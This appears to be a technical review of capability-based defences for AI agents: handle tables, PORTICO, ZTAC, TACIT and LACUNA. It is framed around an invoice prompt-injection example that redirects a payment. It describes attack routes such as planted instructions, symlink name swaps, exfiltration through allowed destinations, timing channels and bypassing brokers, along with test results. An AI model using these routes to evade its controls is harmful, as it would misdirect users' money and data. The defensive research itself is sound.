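Mellafe Zuvic's *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* objects to treating a tool's presence on a menu as permission for every call to it. Someone who designs object-capability systems would agree. The title might seem to reject the tradition that began with Dennis and Van Horn, but the paper uses "capability gates" to mean tool menus.

That designer would also object to the tool itself. In `pay(account, amount)`, the account is a bare name, like `(SYSX)BILL`, and the bank finds permission for the payment in Alice's login. This is ambient authority again, and following Hardy's advice to keep designation and authority together would mean replacing the tool with something like this:

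```
function makePayee(bank, account, limit):
    return new object:
        on pay(amount):
            if amount is a number from 0 to limit:
                limit = limit - amount
                return bank.pay(account, amount)
            otherwise: fail
```

Trusted software would call `makePayee(bank, "5512", 420)` and give the assistant only the resulting object, `printer`. The assistant pays with `printer.pay(420)`, which has no argument for an account number, so it can't send the money to account 8090 instead. Each payment also lowers the limit, so the assistant can't pay the invoice twice.

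Unforgeable references alone would not protect the £420, though. The Tymshare customer named a file they weren't allowed to write to, whereas the thief is allowed to receive money in account 8090. In a payment system built on capabilities, the thief could attach to the invoice a genuine capability to deposit money in that account, and a fooled assistant could use it to send Alice's money there. The `printer` object protects her because her firm, not the invoice, supplied the account in it.

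ScopeGate's list and the `printer` object both need someone outside the model to supply the printer's account number, 5512. With the list, the model can still ask to pay account 8090, so every route to the bank must pass through the check. The assistant can't make that request with `printer`, but a programmer could still get the test on the amount wrong, as Mellafe Zuvic first did with NaN. A check on each call is also easier to introduce, because it can go in front of an existing tool. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public repositories by February 2026, and few of the tools' owners are likely to rebuild them around objects.

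### A capability, or an access list with a receipt?

AgentCap's token seems to belong to both the capability and access-list traditions, since it is unforgeable but comes from a policy check. In Hardy's solution, the compiler already holds its capability when it writes to a file. In AgentCap, the model names a tool and an account, and the token appears only after the policy engine has looked up what this agent may do and approved the call. For a single agent, the rules therefore act as an access list, and the token serves as proof to the gateway that the engine consulted them.

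Capability researchers would not reject the token just because it is a signed document. In *Comparing capability systems*, Karp (2026) counts certificates as one kind of capability system, alongside object references and tokens whose contents mean nothing to the holder. Karp also reports that a standards group working on delegation to AI agents has chosen capabilities and will probably adopt certificates.

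Miller and colleagues classify signed certificates under the model they call "capabilities as keys". A certificate includes the name of the resource it opens, but anyone can write that name without holding the certificate. They consider this model better than access lists at preventing confused deputies, but worse than object capabilities.

Even as a certificate, AgentCap's token omits the details that matter most to Alice, the account and the amount. Its resource is `bank_account/transfers`, and none of its 13 fields gives either detail. The policy engine checks the recipient before issuing the token, but the gateway later checks only that the call matches the token's action and resource. The omission makes no difference when trusted software gets a token and immediately uses it for the call the engine approved.

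When a supervisor passes its token to a worker, it gives the worker authority to act, so the details missing from the token could matter. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao don't explain what would stop a worker from taking a token that its supervisor had obtained for a payment to account 5512 and using it to pay account 8090. Adding the account and amount to the signed fields, and having the gateway compare them with the call, would prevent this.

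## Whether a language model can hold an unforgeable reference

The `printer` object works as a capability because a program can use it only if some other program has passed it along. A language model reads and writes text, so it can't receive an object this way. It can hold at most the word `printer`, which anyone can copy or guess. If a capability has to be unforgeable, a model apparently can't hold one.

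The processes that Dennis and Van Horn described didn't hold unforgeable references either, only numbers that indexed a C-list kept by the supervisor.

A harness can do the supervisor's job for a model. It keeps the capabilities in a table and shows the model a short label for each one, called a handle. The model puts the handle in a tool call, and the harness looks up the matching capability and uses it. The model only ever holds text, as the objection says, but that text doesn't need to be unforgeable if it works only through a table that the model can't change.

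### Paying the printer with a handle

Suppose Alice's address book lists two suppliers, the printer and a paper merchant whose account number is 7304. A harness that uses handles would deal with the £420 invoice like this:

1. Mint: before the model reads anything, trusted code creates a table entry for each supplier in the address book. The entry contains a capability to pay that supplier's account.
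2. Bind: the code ties each entry to Alice's current session and records what it allows, such as payments of up to £500 until 17:00.
3. Show: the harness tells the model that `p1` stands for the printer and `p2` for the paper merchant. The account numbers stay in the table.
4. Look up: the model reads the invoice and outputs `pay("p1", 420)`. The harness looks for `p1` among the entries for Alice's session, which it identifies from its own records.
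5. Check: the harness confirms that the entry is still valid and allows a payment of £420.
6. Act: the harness uses the stored capability, and the bank pays account 5512.
7. Expire: the harness deletes the entry at 17:00, or sooner if the task no longer needs it.

If the thief's line fools the model, it outputs `pay("8090", 420)`. The table has no entry called `8090`, so the call fails. `pay("5512", 420)` would also fail, even though 5512 is the printer's real account, because an account number isn't a handle.

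All this depends on keeping the model from creating handles itself. If the harness also offered a tool such as `add_payee(account)`, a fooled model could create a handle for account 8090 and then pay it. The tool would turn a number into a reference, which E forbids. New handles must arise in ways that Miller's rules allow. The address book supplies Alice's initial conditions. In *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, a process that creates an object may receive a handle to it, which is an example of Miller's parenthood rule.

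If the model leaks `p1` to the thief in an email, the thief can't use it, because the harness looks up `p1` only for calls made in Alice's session. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to several agents working together. Its table records which agent holds each capability, so an agent gains nothing by quoting another's identifier. To share authority, an agent has to ask the software that keeps the table, which creates a new entry allowing no more than the old one. The new entry can cover fewer destinations, so a supervisor with 40 payees could let a worker pay only the printer, which AgentCap's rules didn't permit. Revoking an entry also revokes every entry derived from it.

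Tran-Truong and colleagues tested two open models on 45 cases with planted instructions. One model proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 cases and the other in 44, and the software blocked every one of these proposals. All 45 attacks needed authority that the agents didn't have, so the cases tested the table but not subtler attacks that misuse authority an agent already has.

Guessing is harmless for a different reason. A model that guesses `p2` gets only something Alice's session already holds. Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, also make their handles unpredictable, using a secret key to generate them. If such a handle is 256 bits long and a million are in use, the chance that one guess matches any of them is

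*10⁶ / 2²⁵⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷¹.*

Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents — with agents* reports that Claude retrieved information more accurately when tools replaced long random strings with meaningful names or simple numbers. A harness that looks up handles by session can use short labels safely because it doesn't rely on keeping them secret.

Handles can stand for documents as well as payees. In Ma and Schmid's main example, an agent has to send an invoice to someone for approval. The harness stores the invoice and gives the model a handle, `INV_42`, with a short summary of the vendor, amount and due date. The model can send the invoice without seeing the full text. Ordinary code writes the summary and replaces details such as account numbers with temporary labels, so the model wouldn't see the number 8090. It might still see some of the thief's wording, because the summary can include up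 to 512 characters from a text field.

### Authority left over from a finished job

In the example above, Alice's assistant may pay the printer at ten in the morning and keep a working handle until five. A message it reads at noon could persuade it to pay again. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies this problem in coding agents and presents PORTICO, a system that withdraws a handle once the part of the task that needed it is over.

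PORTICO starts from a task contract, a file that people write in advance. The contract lists what the agent may use at the start, what it may request later, which events end that extra access, and what it may never touch. In the main example, a programmer wants to add a timeout setting (how long a program waits before giving up) to the file `src/api.py` and carry it through to `src/serialization.py`. The agent doesn't need the second file until it has looked at the first:

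| Step | What happens | PORTICO's response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The task starts | Shows handles for `src/api.py`, its test file and the test command |
| 1 | The agent tries to read `notes/packaging.md` | Refuses, since the contract forbids it |
| 2 | The agent requests `src/serialization.py` | Grants the request and adds handles to the next menu |
| 3 | The agent reads and edits the file through those handles | Allows both |
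| 4 | The tests pass | Ends the grant and removes its handles |
| 5 | The agent tries an old serialization handle | Refuses, because the handle is stale |
| 6 | The agent tries the packaging notes again | Refuses |

Santos-Grueiro calls steps 2 and 3 a request-grant-invoke cycle. The request itself doesn't read or change anything, and it can only select a rule already in the contract. If PORTICO grants the request, the agent can invoke a tool with the new handle on its next turn. A handle such as `g0001:r1` belongs to one grant and works only during that grant's epoch, the period when the grant is in force. If PORTICO later grants access to the same file again, it issues a new handle and the old one remains invalid.

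Ending a grant, which Santos-Grueiro calls closure, requires an event that the model can't fake. The event may be a passing test that PORTICO launched, a signal from the software managing the work, or a decision by an authenticated person. If the model writes that it has finished a subgoal, PORTICO records the statement as untrusted text. In Alice's case, the bank's confirmation could close `p1`, and a later email claiming the payment had failed could not reopen it.

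To measure the effect of closure, Santos-Grueiro built a comparison system that issued the same grants at the same times but never revoked them. Both systems completed all ten runs of one test within the contract. When the agent tried to reuse access after closure, PORTICO refused all ten attempts and the comparison system allowed all ten. In a separate audit, a script wrote to a file through a temporary handle and tried to write through it again after closure. PORTICO blocked all six of these stale writes, and the comparison system carried out all six.

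We would expect such a clean split when one system revokes handles and the other doesn't. The tests confirm that closure works as designed, but they don't estimate how often an agent would misuse a leftover handle. Six further cases with a real model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, had the same result, but the researcher instructed the model to reuse the handle.

PORTICO also removes closed handles from the menu the model sees. The harness in *L3M* (2026) similarly offers a model only the tools its tokens cover, and checks each token's scope again when the model makes a call. If that second check is reliable, a shorter menu adds little security, but it might keep the agent from wasting turns on requests that will fail.

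The evidence for that is mixed. Santos-Grueiro gave one agent PORTICO's short menu and another a broad menu with the same rules behind it. Neither agent carried out a forbidden action in 20 runs. PORTICO blocked 67 proposals with the short menu and 84 with the broad one. On a different group of tasks, it blocked 48 with the short menu and 39 with the broad one. A low count isn't necessarily a good sign. The system that never revoked anything blocked only 60 proposals in the first group, perhaps because it had fewer grounds for blocking them.

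PORTICO's contract also limits its protection. When Santos-Grueiro deliberately changed the contract so that the agent could request the packaging notes, the agent got access to them. If a grant ends while a tool call is under way, the harness has to check the handle again just before the call takes effect. Otherwise the agent could finish an action it no longer has permission to start.

### The name on the check and the file that opens

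A valid handle can also refer to the wrong thing if its table entry contains a name that the harness has to look up later. Suppose the entry for `p1` reads "the printer's account in the address book". The harness looks there, finds 5512 and approves the payment. If somebody changes the account in the address book before the harness looks it up again to send the money, the money goes to a different account. Storing 5512 in the entry prevents this, though the harness would then pay the old account if the printer changed banks.

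Files have the same problem. A path such as `src/serialization.py` leads to whichever file has that name at the moment a program opens it. Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, argues that many successful attacks on coding agents exploit this gap, and finds it in five places:

| What the check examines | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| A file's path | The file that the operating system opens |
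| A command and its options | What the program does with those options |
| The files in a project | Code that the version-control program runs because of them |
| A location in the agent's workspace | A program that some other tool runs from there later |
| A request that a person approves | The request that finally runs |

People, like programs, can be misled about what a name refers to. In July 2026, researchers disclosed that six coding assistants would write to a project file that was really a link to a file elsewhere on the user's computer. The assistants asked for approval first, but showed the user the link's name instead of the name of the file they would change.

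Commey's remedy, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), assumes that an attacker already controls the agent completely. The agent runs in a cell, a sandbox in which it can't open its own project files or start other programs. It has to send a signed request to a separate program called the broker. The broker then works through six stages:

1. Authenticate the request, to confirm which cell sent it.
2. Resolve the names in it to the actual file, program or network address.
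3. Decide whether the policy allows the action on that object.
4. Hold the request for a person if the policy requires approval.
5. Carry out the action on the object it has resolved.
6. Record the result.

The order of the second and third stages matters most. If the agent asks for `config.txt` and that name is a link to `.env`, where programs often keep passwords, the broker applies its rules for `.env`, and a person reviewing the request sees `.env`. When the broker opens the file, it checks that the file's inode, the number the file system uses to identify it, matches the one it authorized. If it doesn't match, the read fails.

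An approval in ZTAC covers one cell, one exact request and the object the reviewer saw. It expires after ten minutes and works only once. If the name in the request now refers to a different file, the approval no longer matches.

Other designs apply the same principle to other kinds of action. The system in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) finds the actual resource before it applies its policy, and the caller's description can't override what it finds. Ma and Schmid's design computes a code from a secret key and the complete request, including the recipient, whereas AgentCap's token left out the account and the amount. The program that carries out the action recomputes the code and refuses the request if anything in it has changed.

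Commey tested ZTAC with 74 scripted attacks, ten of which reproduced publicly disclosed incidents. The comparison systems were an allowlist of tools and commands, and the same allowlist with a sandbox around the commands that the agent runs. The table gives the number of attacks that succeeded:

| Type of attack | Total | Allowlist | Allowlist and command sandbox | ZTAC | Held for review by ZTAC |
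|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Running programs | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Files left for other tools to run | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Network | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Forged or repeated requests | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Misused approvals | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Going around the broker | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 74 | 66 | 56 | 2 | 14 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the simpler systems, which have no approval step and so could hardly pass the approval tests. Both still did badly on files and programs, which they were supposed to protect. The 14 attacks that ZTAC held for review count as contained only if the reviewer refuses them. The two attacks that succeeded hid a secret in traffic to an address the policy allowed, which no check on the destination would catch.

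Much of ZTAC's protection comes from leaving the agent no way to act except through the broker. When the agent had the broker but no sandbox, all ten attempts to bypass the broker succeeded. A handle table would fail in the same way if the model could also run a command that used Alice's password to contact the bank directly.

The flaws in ZTAC itself may be the strongest evidence for Commey's argument. Commey found eight while building the tests and reviewing the code, and seven were gaps between a name and an object. In an early version, for example, an approval covered only the wording of a request, so it stayed valid after the name in the request came to refer to a different file. Commey fixed all eight but reports that extending the tests kept revealing new cases.

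A designer of capability systems might answer that ZTAC needs this much work because its agents still ask for files by name. If a handle stood for a file that the harness had already opened, there would be no name to look up again. That would remove the first gap in Commey's list, but not all of them. A version-control program given a handle to a project folder would still read and apply any settings inside it, and a handle doesn't determine what an unfamiliar option does.

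### Picking the wrong handle

Suppose the harness makes none of these mistakes, and Alice's assistant correctly holds both `p1` and `p2`. An email from the paper merchant falsely claims that the printer has sold its unpaid invoices, and that Alice should pay the merchant instead. The assistant believes it and outputs `pay("p2", 420)`. The handle is valid, the amount is within the limit, and the money goes to account 7304. Miller and colleagues never claimed that capabilities would prevent this kind of error.

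A few such errors appeared in Ma and Schmid's tests. They ran 629 attacks from AgentDojo against GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Without a defense, 31.48% of the attacks succeeded. With SecureClaw, four did (0.64%), and none of them broke its checks. In three, the agent took a permitted kind of action toward a target the attacker had chosen, and in the other it changed the wrong item in a workspace. Four cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that when a harness enforces its other rules, many of the attacks that still succeed do so because the agent chooses the wrong target.

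Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, directly measured how often models make wrong choices without an attacker. They gave five models 60 office tasks, such as emailing "Alex" when the address book contained more than one Alex. The models never chose the wrong tool, but with the four methods that required them to act, they chose the wrong person, file or event in 24.0% to 26.0% of runs.

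That figure depends heavily on the tasks. When models had to act directly, they were always wrong on calendar tasks that depended on timing, wrong in 20% of runs where names collided, and never wrong where the request was clear. Some requests were truly ambiguous, and the researchers counted any action on those as an error. Two other methods, which let the agent ask a question instead of acting, eliminated wrong choices but completed fewer than half as many tasks.

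An experiment on wrong handles could add an attacker to this kind of test. Each run would give an agent an invoice and a list of valid payee handles, exactly one of which Alice intends it to use. Some runs would contain no interference, some would include payees with similar names, and some would include a message arguing for the wrong payee. The wrong-handle rate would be

*W = payments the harness accepts for a payee Alice did not intend / all runs.*

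The attacker's contribution would be the rate with the attacker's message minus the rate without interference. The researchers would have to report questions and refusals separately, because an agent that never paid anyone would have a perfect *W*.

They would also need a rule for what counts as an attack. *MetaPI* (2026), which describes a method for building prompt-injection tests, bases its rule on who owns the text. A biller may change the amount on its own invoice, so an agent that follows the change hasn't fallen for an injection, but an agent that makes the same change because of an unrelated email has. By this rule, the paper merchant may decide what its own invoices say but has no authority over the printer's invoices.

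Each attack should be paired with a similar but legitimate case, such as one in which the printer really has sold its invoices. Otherwise, an agent could score well by ignoring every change of payee. The two cases must also differ in something the agent can check. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) proves that if an agent receives the same information when an action is right and when it is wrong, no policy can avoid both kinds of error. An agent that could consult a trusted record of the printer's debts would have a fair chance of handling both cases correctly.

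The researchers could separate the model's mistakes from the harness's protection by using a method from *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026). The method records a model's request once and replays it under different rules, so any difference in the outcome comes from the rules. For example, they could send a request to pay the paper merchant to a harness with handles for every supplier, and then to one with a handle for the printer alone. They would also need fresh runs, because a model that sees a different list of payees may choose differently.

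The number and style of the handles should vary too. Testing lists of 2, 10 and 40 payees would show whether a longer address book helps the attacker. Meaningful labels such as `printer` might help the model choose correctly, as Anthropic's experience suggests, but they would also let an attacker name the wrong payee convincingly. Showing that *W* is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 error-free runs for each combination. If *W* stayed that low with 40 payees, the harness could safely show the model Alice's whole address book. If *W* rose with the length of the list, the harness should offer only the payees that might be relevant to the current invoice.

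## Agents that write programs in a capability-safe language

A harness needs a table of handles because a model can write only text, but that text can be a program, and a running program can hold real references. Suppose the harness runs the model's programs and starts each one with a variable, `printer`, that holds the payment object described earlier. When the model writes `printer.pay(420)`, the language resolves `printer` to that object. In a language like E, a program can act only through references it holds, so writing `8090` achieves nothing.

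*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), another version of the conference paper mentioned earlier, describes a system of this kind called TACIT. The agent submits short programs in a restricted form of Scala 3. The compiler, which translates programs into a form a computer can run, first checks each one and rejects any that might use a capability it doesn't have. Scala's compiler enforces most of the rules before a program runs, so a rejected program has no effects, whereas E enforced its rules while the program was running.

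### Types that list capabilities

Many languages give each value a type, such as `String` for text, and their compilers use types to catch mistakes like multiplying a name by a date. Scala's capture checking extends the type with a capture set, a list of the capabilities the value can reach.

Suppose a program holds `log`, a capability to write to a file, and creates this function:

```
(s: String) => log.write(s)
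```

The function takes some text and writes it to the file. Its type is:

```
String ->{log} Unit
```

`String` is the argument type, `Unit` means that the function returns nothing useful, and `{log}` is the capture set. The function needs its reference to `log` to work, so it keeps that reference wherever the program passes it. The compiler infers the capture set from the function's code, so an agent can't hide a capability by leaving it out. Like Miller's bounds on authority, the set includes everything the function could use and may include things it never does. A plain arrow, as in `String -> Unit`, describes a pure function, which holds no capabilities.

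Capture sets also let Scala allow global capabilities, which any code can use just by naming them. Traditional object-capability languages ban these, so programmers have to pass each capability from the start of the program to wherever the code needs it. Scala's *Tracked Capabilities Overview* notes that this usually means reorganizing existing software. In Scala, the console can be a global capability because any function that prints to it has that capability in its type.

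### Borrowing a folder

An agent using TACIT gets access to files by asking for a folder. In slightly simplified form, a request looks like this:

```
requestFileSystem("/firm/invoices") { fs =>
    fs.access("march.txt").read()
}
```

The request creates `fs`, a capability for that folder, and runs the code between the braces. When the code finishes, `fs` stops working. Opening a file outside the folder fails at run time, since the compiler can't always determine in advance which path a program will use.

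An agent might try to keep the access for later:

```
val later = requestFileSystem("/firm/invoices") { fs =>
    () => fs.access("march.txt").read()
}
```

This code returns a function that reads the file when called. The function needs `fs`, so its type is `() ->{fs} String`. But `later` is outside the braces, where `fs` doesn't exist, so its type can't refer to `fs` and the compiler rejects the program. It would do the same if the agent put the function in a list or stored it in an outside variable. In one of the researchers' tests, an agent tried to return a list of open files from such a block, and the compiler stopped it.

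Handles can't outlast a finished job in TACIT, so it doesn't have to find and withdraw them as PORTICO did. The block doesn't prevent the agent from requesting the same folder again, but the operator limits what the agent can request. Glama's *TACIT*, a directory's copy of the project's later documentation, lists settings for the folders, commands and websites that an agent may request, and by default a request for files can't reach beyond the folder in which TACIT is running. In effect, the agent holds one large capability for everything inside these limits and selects from it by name, much as a process did with one of Dennis and Van Horn's directories.

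### Features the agent may not use

Capture sets would be worthless if a program could mislead the compiler, and ordinary Scala lets programmers do that when they are sure they know better. TACIT's design relies on safe mode, a setting that removes these features from the agent's programs. Scala's *Safe Mode* gives six restrictions:

| Restriction in safe mode | What an agent could do without it |
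|---|---|
| No unchecked type conversions or pattern matches | relabel a function that writes to a file as pure |
| No use of the `caps.unsafe` module | turn off tracking for a variable |
| No `@unchecked` annotations | tell the compiler to skip a check |
| No runtime reflection | find and call code by name while the program runs |
| Capture checking always on | hold capabilities that no type records |
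| No global code unless it is itself safe | call a library that has hidden effects |

Some code still has to open files and send email. A library's author can mark such code `@assumeSafe`, which exempts it from the restrictions, but must then ensure by other means that it is safe. In Scala's example, a mailer shows each message to the user and sends it only if the user agrees. The agent can call this mailer but not the unrestricted mailer it uses. The agent also can't use `@assumeSafe` itself, because it could then approve its own code, as the software company VirtusLab points out in *Safe Scala*.

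The guarantee depends on this trusted code and on the compiler. Researchers have machine-checked proofs for the basic system of capture sets, but Odersky and colleagues say that safe mode still needs a proof. The compiler has also had relevant bugs. In *Capture leak when using varargs?*, a thread on a Scala forum, a user found a case in which the checker lost track of a capability, and a reply added that the checker would even have accepted the function as pure. A fix followed. According to an early version of the project's documentation, lampepfl's *TACIT*, TACIT did not yet use safe mode and instead relied on a program that searched the agent's code for forbidden patterns. The later documentation lists safe mode as on by default.

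### Data that a model can process without reading

Suppose Alice's firm wants an agent to work on a confidential contract, but the agent's model runs on another company's computers. A sandbox that limits which files and websites the agent can access wouldn't keep the contract private, because the agent is allowed to read the file and to send text to its model, and doing both leaks the contract.

TACIT returns the contents of such a file in a wrapper called `Classified`. Its main operation is `map`:

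```
class Classified[T]:
    def map[U](f: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

`T` and `U` stand for any types. `map` applies a function to the contents and puts the result in a new wrapper. The plain arrow in `T -> U` means that the function must be pure. The compiler accepts this program, which removes blank space from the ends of the contract and saves the result as another confidential file:

```
requestFileSystem("/firm") { fs =>
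    val contract = fs.access("secrets/contract.txt").readClassified()
    val tidy = contract.map(text => text.trim)
    fs.access("secrets/tidy.txt").writeClassified(tidy)
}
```

It rejects this one, which tries to copy the text into a public file:

```
requestFileSystem("/firm") { fs =>
    val contract = fs.access("secrets/contract.txt").readClassified()
    contract.map(text => fs.access("public/copy.txt").write(text))
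}
```

The function in the second program uses `fs`, so its type is `String ->{fs} Unit`, but `map` requires `String -> Unit`. Printing the text would also fail, because printing needs a capability too. Like the calculator that Cassie confined, a pure function has no references to the outside, and the compiler can verify this without running the function.

If the agent prints a `Classified` value outside `map`, its model receives only `Classified(****)`. TACIT can send the real text to the user's terminal through a separate channel.

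Summarizing a contract, unlike trimming it, is hard to do without understanding the text, so the agent's program passes the wrapped text to a second model that the firm trusts, perhaps one on its own computers, and gets back a wrapped summary. The second model has no tools and must not retain information from one request to the next. Capture checking can confirm that the program gives the model no capabilities, but whoever runs the model has to ensure that it keeps no record of the text. The quality of the summary depends on this second model, which may be weaker than the planning model.

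### Testing for leaks

To test the wrapper, Odersky and colleagues gave agents a software project with a folder of secrets, including API keys (passwords that programs use) and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 planted instructions, making 120 trials. Another 11 trials used malicious requests from the user instead of planted instructions. Five of these requests asked directly for secrets, and six used a pretext such as an emergency change of passwords. The researchers ran all 131 trials with each of two models, once with the secrets in `Classified` wrappers and once with them as plain text. A trial counted as a leak if any secret appeared in the agent's output.

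| Model | Type of trial | Leaks with wrapper | Leaks without wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 120 with planted instructions | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 malicious requests | 0 | 2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 120 with planted instructions | 0 | 3 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 11 malicious requests | 0 | 8 |

Both models therefore kept the secrets in 100% of trials with the wrapper. Without it, Sonnet 4.6 kept them in 98.5% and MiniMax M2.5 in 91.6%.

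Sonnet 4.6 had already resisted every planted instruction, so the wrapper's whole benefit for that model comes from two malicious requests. A supporter of training could reasonably take this as evidence for it, but the wrapper worked equally well for a model that gave up secrets in eight of the 11 malicious trials, and it should work for a model that is trying to leak them. As with ScopeGate, the trials are more useful for finding mistakes in the rules than for estimating a failure rate.

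The malicious requests are also a slightly odd test of this design. TACIT is meant to keep secrets from the model and the company running it, and has a separate channel for showing them to the user. An impostor at the user's terminal might be able to read a secret in that channel even though it never appeared in the agent's output.

The wrapper didn't make the ordinary tasks harder. Sonnet 4.6 completed 99.2% of them with it and 83.3% without it, and MiniMax M2.5 completed 90.0% with it and 88.3% without it. The researchers suspect that Sonnet's large gain comes partly from their setup, because without the wrapper the model often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an attack.

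### What it costs to write Scala

Models have seen much less Scala than Python, and very little Scala with capture sets. To find out whether this matters, Odersky and colleagues compared agents that wrote Scala with agents that made ordinary tool calls. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, three models each scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher in Scala. The researchers credit the clearer structure of the data that Scala functions return and the compiler's error messages. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% in Scala and 43.3% with ordinary tools, a difference of five problems that could easily be chance.

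The compiler rejected between 0.32% and 7.93% of the programs on τ²-bench, depending on the model and the type of task. The agent usually fixed the error in one or two attempts. Many errors had nothing to do with security, such as misusing the dollar sign, which has a special meaning in some Scala strings. Each check took less than a second.

People also have to write the library through which the agent acts. The shared part of TACIT is about 1,000 lines of Scala, and the airline and the shop each needed a few hundred more. Odersky's group has since built a coding agent called ATC on TACIT. The Scala Days talk *Making the AI agents safe with Scala* presents CapybaraClaw, a project for agents that run continuously.

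### TACIT on AgentDojo

The researchers also tested TACIT on AgentDojo, the same collection of simulated tasks as in AgentCap's tests. They compared their results with published figures for CaMeL, a system that tracks where data came from while a program runs. CaMeL also has agents write programs, but in a small subset of Python that, according to Odersky and colleagues, doesn't let them define their own functions. The table gives the share of users' tasks that each system completed:

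| Tasks | Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL | Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT | o4-mini-high, CaMeL | o4-mini-high, TACIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% | 56.9% | 62.5% | 59.0% |
| Office work | 53.8% | 50.5% | 81.4% | 52.9% |
| Slack | 48.6% | 40.0% | 68.6% | 47.6% |
| Travel | 1.4% | 64.3% | 74.3% | 68.6% |

Odersky and colleagues call these results comparable. That is fair for banking, but with o4-mini-high, TACIT's completion rate was 29 percentage points lower on the office tasks and 21 points lower on the Slack tasks. CaMeL's 1.4% on the travel tasks with Gemini looks like a failure specific to that combination.

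One of 1,926 attacks on TACIT succeeded. A user asked the agent to book a hotel, and the attacker added a recommendation for a different hotel to the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, including the attacker's recommendation. AgentDojo counted this as a success for the attacker because the other hotel's name appeared in the answer. The researchers attribute this result to the scoring and note that their rules allow public reviews to reach the user.

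In the banking tasks, much of this protection comes from putting files and past transactions in wrappers, so the model that plans the work never reads the attacker's text. If it needs a detail from a file, its program asks a second model to extract it. But the function that sends money, as published, doesn't list any capability, and according to the agent's instructions, side effects inside `map` happen immediately. A program can apparently make a payment from inside the wrapper, using an account number the planning model has never seen. If Alice's altered invoice went through this system, the second model might well extract 8090, and the program would pay that account.

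### What the compiler leaves unchecked

Outside the wrapper, the compiler would accept `pay("8090", 420)`, as LangChain's default checks would, because the arguments have the right types. Odersky and colleagues say that TACIT doesn't prevent wrong answers or logical errors.

The wrapper limits who can read a file but not what anyone writes to it. The later documentation warns that an agent can wrap any text and save it over a confidential file, such as the list of keys that controls who can log in to a computer. Operators can turn off writing to confidential files. The same version lets a program send wrapped data to an approved website. If anyone can open an account on that website, the program might be allowed to send the data to an attacker's account.

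A program could also leak information through timing. The function inside `map` might finish at once if the first digit of a secret is even and run for a second if it is odd. The agent could then learn whether the digit is even or odd by measuring the delay. Neither TACIT's guarantees nor Miller's cover such covert channels.

External commands are a larger gap in practice. Once the agent's program starts another program, such as `git`, Scala's types no longer apply, and the only protection left is the list of allowed commands. Commey's tests showed how much an allowed command can do. Odersky and colleagues recommend keeping the list short and also using a sandbox. According to the project's documentation, users should also disable the agent's built-in tools for files, commands and the web, because an agent that still has them can bypass TACIT completely.

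VirtusLab notes that agents are useful largely because they can read and understand files, emails and web pages. If a firm wraps too much of its data, its agent can't do much with it, and more checking wouldn't solve that problem.

### A gap in the program for the model to fill

In TACIT, the agent runs outside Scala and sends programs in. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, a paper from the same group, put the call to the model inside an ordinary program:

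```
def payInvoice(printer: Payee^, invoice: String): Receipt =
    agent("pay this invoice")
```

The caret marks `printer` as a capability for the compiler to track. The call to `agent` leaves a gap, which Zhao and colleagues call a hole. When the program reaches it, the model writes code to fill it, and the compiler checks that code as if a programmer had typed it there. The code must produce a `Receipt`, and it can use only the variables and functions in scope at that point in the program. Zhao and colleagues therefore describe the scope as the agent's permission set. Here it includes `printer` and the text of the invoice. As long as safe mode is on and the programmer hasn't also left the general `pay` function in scope, the model can't write code that pays account 8090, whatever instructions the invoice contains.

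The compiler accepts or rejects the model's code as a whole. In one example, the model writes code that subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns a sentence where the program needs a number. The compiler rejects the code, so the balance stays at 100. In a language that checks types only at run time, the subtraction would happen before the error appeared.

LACUNA also makes the `Classified` wrapper more flexible. In TACIT, the planning model has to write the function passed to `map` without seeing the contents. In LACUNA, that function can contain a hole for a trusted local model to fill after reading the contents, and the compiler still requires the resulting code to be pure.

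Zhao and colleagues ran the AgentDojo attacks on LACUNA with the same two models. LACUNA completed more tasks than TACIT in seven of the eight comparisons, but eight of 1,898 attacks succeeded, seven of them with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers don't describe the successful attacks individually, but note that the compiler won't block an attacker who gets the model to misuse a capability the task needs.

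LACUNA also reduced agents' performance more than TACIT did in its tests. On τ²-bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 76.0% of 392 tasks with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls, although Zhao and colleagues describe the two as on par. A weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, solved 29.1% and 33.2% respectively, and on one group of telephone-company tasks the compiler rejected 89% of its code. These agents ran with reasoning turned off and had one attempt at each task, so turning reasoning on or allowing more attempts might narrow the gap. A model's skill at writing Scala clearly affects how much work it gets done in this design, but doesn't affect safety.

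The programmer decides what is in scope at each hole. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the type system enforces least authority but can't determine what that authority should be.

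## Attacks that work through values and influence

Suppose Alice has agreed a price of £420 with the printer, and a dishonest employee there changes the invoice to £4,200. The programmer has left only `printer` in scope, so the model writes `printer.pay(4200)`. A compiler that tracks capabilities would accept this, because it pays the right supplier through a capability that the firm gave the assistant for this purpose. The earlier version of `printer` would have blocked the payment because trusted software had built in a limit of £420, but that software had to have the agreed price beforehand.

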